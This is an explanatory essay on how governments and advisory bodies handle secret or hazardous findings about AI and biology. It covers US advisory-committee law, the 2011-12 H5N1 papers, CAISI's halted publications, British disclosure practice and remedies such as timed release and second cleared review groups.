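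A government can often release the foreign test results once it no longer needs to protect the person who supplied them. But the weapon-making step may still be dangerous in thirty years, and nobody can take it back after publication. Classifying it does not stop a researcher elsewhere from discovering it.

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. No comparable law covers AI or biology, where officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. A developer that finds its model can design a new toxin therefore has considerable freedom to decide whom to tell.

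The US government has started to classify some of its own findings about AI. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses that process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

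Hiding the test questions makes sense, because a published test can leak into the next model's training data and may show attackers what to try. The reason for keeping the threshold secret is less clear. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the American process with the EU's published criteria. Because the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is public, anyone can argue that it is too high or too low. If the NSA moved its threshold to spare a favoured company, outsiders could not tell.

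### How an American committee closes its meetings

FACA, which opens the meetings of federal advisory committees by default, borrows its exceptions from the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976. The Sunshine Act applies to agencies run by several presidential appointees, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The U.S. Code lists ten grounds for closing a meeting. Those most likely to apply to AI cover:

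- matters that an executive order allows officials to keep secret, if they have classified them properly;
- trade secrets and confidential commercial information;
- records of criminal investigations, if disclosure would do certain kinds of harm, such as interfering with a prosecution;
- information whose early release would seriously frustrate something an agency proposes to do.

None of the ten grounds covers information just because it is dangerous. If a university team told a committee about an unclassified method of causing mass harm, officials would have to fit the discussion under one of them, perhaps by arguing that disclosure would frustrate a planned safety measure. This gap gives officials a reason to classify hazardous material whenever they can, which may keep it from the outside scientists best able to assess it.

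The U.S. Code's *Advisory committee procedures* (2022) lets the President or the head of the relevant agency close any part of a meeting that meets one of the grounds for closure. The decision must be in writing and give reasons, and the committee must then publish a summary of its activities at least once a year. The current federal rules, eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), require a notice citing the ground to appear at least seven days before the meeting, down from 15 under the previous rules. The President can shorten this period for reasons of national security.

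These safeguards are weaker than those the Sunshine Act imposes on agencies. An agency's members must vote on closing a meeting, publish each member's vote within a day and list everyone they expect to attend. They must normally keep a full transcript or recording, which a judge can review in private if someone sues. FACA adopted the Act's grounds for closing meetings without these checks, so a judge reviewing an advisory committee's closed session might have only the minutes.

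A committee can also avoid having to decide whether to close a meeting by giving the work to a subcommittee. GSA, the agency that oversees FACA, reasoned in its 2001 rules, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, that there was no legal basis for applying the act to a subcommittee that reports to a parent committee, because it is not an "advisory committee". Under the current rules, a subcommittee need not include anyone from the parent committee. It loses its exemption if it advises an official directly, or if the parent adopts its advice without further deliberation.

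Some private drafting is unavoidable, because a committee of two dozen people can't write a report in a public meeting. The rule is reasonable if the parent committee then debates the draft properly. But outsiders see only the final discussion, so they can't easily tell whether members examined the draft or merely approved it. The regulations also give nobody a right to enforce them in court.

### The science advisers' report on AI risk

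The Super Intelligence Force commissioned a risk report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, and each of the report's subjects could justify closing part of a meeting. The NSA's cyber results are classified, a biosecurity briefing might be too, and evidence about control of AI models would come mostly from companies that consider it confidential.

The council could therefore assign the report to a subcommittee of company engineers and intelligence officials, let them meet in private for months, and approve the result after an hour's public discussion. That would be lawful if the council really deliberated during that hour. Full members could also meet privately to gather facts, as long as they did not deliberate.

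The premature-disclosure ground would be harder to use because it does not apply once an agency has told the public what it proposes to do, and the Force has already announced its plan for an early-warning system. Jay Clayton would also find it hard to use his power to exempt committees that his intelligence office establishes or "utilizes". The rules define "utilizes" as actual management or control, and commissioning a report from the President's council probably falls short of that.

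No notice of a council meeting about the risk report has been found. Other federal committees have announced even their closed meetings this year. NIST (2026), the standards institute to which CAISSI belongs, gave notice of a partly closed meeting of its advisers in June. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) announced a fully closed meeting of a defence science board from 14 to 16 July. The council may have left the work to a subcommittee so far, or it may not have started deliberating. If it plans to approve the report before the Force's own deadline of 12 February 2027, it should normally publish a notice by 5 February.

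The council has held partly closed meetings under earlier presidents. Bureauify's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting* reproduces the notice for one of them. Under Obama, the closed part was typically about an hour with the President, and the public could watch the rest. A similar division would suit the risk report, with the NSA's briefing closed and the discussion of its policy implications open.

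Officials have a further incentive to keep the whole report secret. Within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the President or a delegate must tell Congress what has happened to its recommendations. The eCFR rule refers only to public reports, so a wholly classified one would apparently avoid this modest duty. Publishing even a short version that includes the recommendations should trigger it.

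### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known attempt to publish around a hazardous finding concerned H5N1 bird flu. More than half of the people known to have caught the virus had died, but it seldom spread between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made a virus that carried an H5N1 surface protein and could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

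The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel made up mostly of outside scientists, to review both papers. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The advice was not binding, but the journals delayed publication.

The board also wanted the missing details to go to scientists and health officials who needed them. This is tiered disclosure, in which a restricted group gets the full finding and the public gets a reduced version. But nobody had a system for deciding who qualified in dozens of countries, or for stopping recipients from passing the details on. At a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, experts concluded that no such system could be ready soon, and favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.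 Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so people outside any restricted group had already heard about them.

The NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the two scientists and received a classified intelligence briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

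The board announced the vote totals and its reasons. It judged that the revised papers did not contain information that would immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains. Fouchier's new version also made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of the virus. The government had just adopted a policy for overseeing such research, which reassured some members.

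Once the papers were out, other virologists could check the ferret results and argue about whether the mutations were useful for surveillance, but they could not tell whether the intelligence briefing was accurate or how many votes it had changed. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, complained in a letter to officials that they had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result. Officials disputed this, and the letter became public only because someone leaked it.

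The government could have published the agenda, the list of speakers and a statement from the six dissenters without helping anyone make a virus or exposing an intelligence source. An AI panel in the same position should separate the record of how it reached its decision from the finding, because the record is rarely as dangerous.

The reversal does not show that the first vote was a mistake. Withholding the details for a few months did little harm, and the board could reverse that decision, whereas published details could not have been withdrawn.

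### CAISSI's silence

In June 2026, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and carried by Hindustan Times. The White House also had the centre remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, but the centre continued testing internally. This account makes the centre's small staff and budget a much less likely reason for its silence.

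The centre was still not publishing its research in November, after the order's 60-day deadline for setting up the classified tests had passed. That month, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) described the centre's informal reporting line to the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Journalists and campaigners have not been able to supply the missing information. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing scheme to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. The two sides had reached an agreement in September.

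Critics worry about secrecy as well as altered findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal reporting line also leaves few records, which makes interference with the centre's findings harder to detect. If a White House official telephoned staff and asked them to soften a result, a later inquiry might find no record of the request.

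One argument for having the centre report to the White House is that it had little influence before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's most powerful models days before the government forced the model offline, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. People the President listens to made that decision. The centre's testing protects nobody if nobody consults it, and staff who report to the White House may at least be heard before the next decision. They can also discuss classified intelligence there, which they could not put in a public report.

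This argument supports a reporting line to the White House but does little to justify withholding results from the public, since the White House could hear a result first and the public a few weeks later. Publishing would also help keep the centre useful to the President, because staff who know that outsiders will read their work have a reason to resist pressure to change it. Some results would still have to stay secret, but nobody has shown that the assessments the centre published before June helped an attacker.

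### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute still publishes, though it is at least as close to its government as CAISI is to its own. According to Transformer, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Its larger budget explains some of the difference in output, but CAISI published on its small budget until officials told it to stop.

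The institute leaves out of its publications any details that would be hazardous or would breach a company's confidence. In May 2024 it published results for five models, identified only by colours, and reported that several of them answered more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates. It did not disclose the questions or which company had made each model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that the time the institute's experts needed to break one kind of safeguard had risen from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, but it did not explain how to break either model's safeguard.

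Some of the British institute's findings reach the public through developers. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models both list weaknesses that the institute found, and none that the American centre found. These lists give outsiders a partial check, since a company would not normally invent a flaw in its own product, but outsiders cannot tell which other flaws the company and the institute decided to leave out.

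The UK government also compiles a classified general assessment of risks, the National Security Risk Assessment, and draws a public National Risk Register from it. After a House of Lords committee called for more openness in 2021, the government based the 2023 register much more closely on the classified version. The register places each scored risk in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent, over two years for malicious acts and five for most other risks. It omits or merges some malicious risks.

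Publishing a probability band gives the public useful information without revealing any intelligence. If the register put the chance of a certain kind of attack at between 1 and 5 per cent, a hospital could plan for it, and an outside expert could object that the band was too low. Readers still could not see which evidence had led officials to that band. The lowest band also has the same weakness as the climate panel's lowest term, because it covers everything from one chance in 500 down to zero. The 2023 edition treated AI as a long-term, "chronic" risk and gave it no score.

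### Remedies

An advisory body can use several methods to tell the public something about a finding that it can't publish in full.

| Method | What the public can verify | What it must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearance for some members of an open panel | Who they are, and whether they support the conclusion | That the secret evidence supports it, and that officials showed them all of it |
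| A full report and a public version | The evidence and reasoning left in the public version | That the cuts did not change the conclusion |
| A conclusion and confidence level only | Whether similar judgements prove right over the years | The evidence and the method |
| A log of what was withheld | How much is missing, and the reason given for each item | That the log is complete and the reasons are true |
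| Timed release | Everything released, after the date | The advice, until then |
| A second cleared group | That a check took place, and whether the groups agreed | That both groups are competent and independent |

**Cleared members.** If only five members of a panel of 15 may read secret material, the other ten have to accept their word or ignore what they say. The panel could vote twice, once on the public evidence and again after the cleared members have reported, and publish both results to show whether the secret evidence made a difference. The NSABB could have done this in March 2012 by voting before and after the intelligence briefing. A bigger difficulty is that the government controls clearances and could refuse one to a critic. The method would hardly work for the UN panel, whose members come from countries that spy on one another.

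In 2004 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, wrote a classified report on whether terrorists could attack the pools where nuclear plants store used fuel. The public version came out in April 2005, after a long argument with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over what it could contain. The commission had already sent Congress a public response that disputed some of the recommendations, so people could read the rebuttal before the report. A government that commissions both a classified and a public version should therefore set a deadline for the public one and publish no reply before it appears.

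The public version must also keep the dissents and the levels of confidence, which the public version of the American government's 2002 estimate on Iraq largely omitted. Someone who wrote neither version could read both and certify that they reach the same conclusions. In AI, this person should not work for a developer or for the officials who made the cuts.

A panel might publish only its conclusion, such as that it has medium confidence that current models would not help a beginner make a nerve agent. This is quick and reveals little, but readers cannot check the test for mistakes. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking might find nothing wrong even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. A reader told only that the agent passed would not know whether the testers had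 checked the earlier steps or just the booking. The panel could at least describe the type of test, the number of attempts and who ran it.

Sometimes even the conclusion is hazardous. Before 2011, some virologists doubted that H5N1 could ever spread through the air between mammals. Merely announcing that it could do so would have given another laboratory reason to try. A panel that discovers an unexpected route to mass harm might have to tell the public only that it has sent the government an urgent warning.

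Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, marks each deletion in its published reports with three asterisks, so readers can see where something is missing and press for it. A log of what was withheld would add the reason for each deletion. It should state whether the material is classified, hazardous, commercially confidential or some combination. Having to write "classified, not hazardous" beside a failed safety test would make an official consider whether the classification was justified.

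A log can reveal secret information just by listing a document. American classification rules allow an agency to refuse to say whether a document exists if its existence is classified. An AI panel could leave such items out of its log and publish only how many it had omitted. A high number would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

**Timed release.** Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A similar delay would suit many findings about AI safeguards, since a company can fix or withdraw the model. American officials generally have to declassify documents after 25 years unless an exemption applies, so a classified assessment of 2026 models might stay secret until the end of 2051. An AI panel should set a much earlier review date for anything classified only to protect an operation or a policy still under discussion. Timed release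 is the wrong method for a weapon recipe, because the recipe will still be dangerous when the delay ends.

**A second cleared group.** This is the only method on the list that tests the secret evidence before anyone has to act on it. The second group should work from the raw evidence, since a group that reads only the first one's report will probably repeat its omissions. The choice of members matters even more. If the same agency picks both groups, it could choose two friendly ones, or choose the second for the answer it was likely to give, as happened with Team B.

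Congress could choose the second group for the President's risk report. The Sunshine Act does not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress, and Congress's intelligence committees already have staff with clearances. The committees could hire outside AI specialists, show them the NSA's test results and publish one sentence on whether they agreed with the council. The administration would then no longer be the only judge of its own classified evidence, though the public would still have to trust people it had not chosen and evidence it had not seen.
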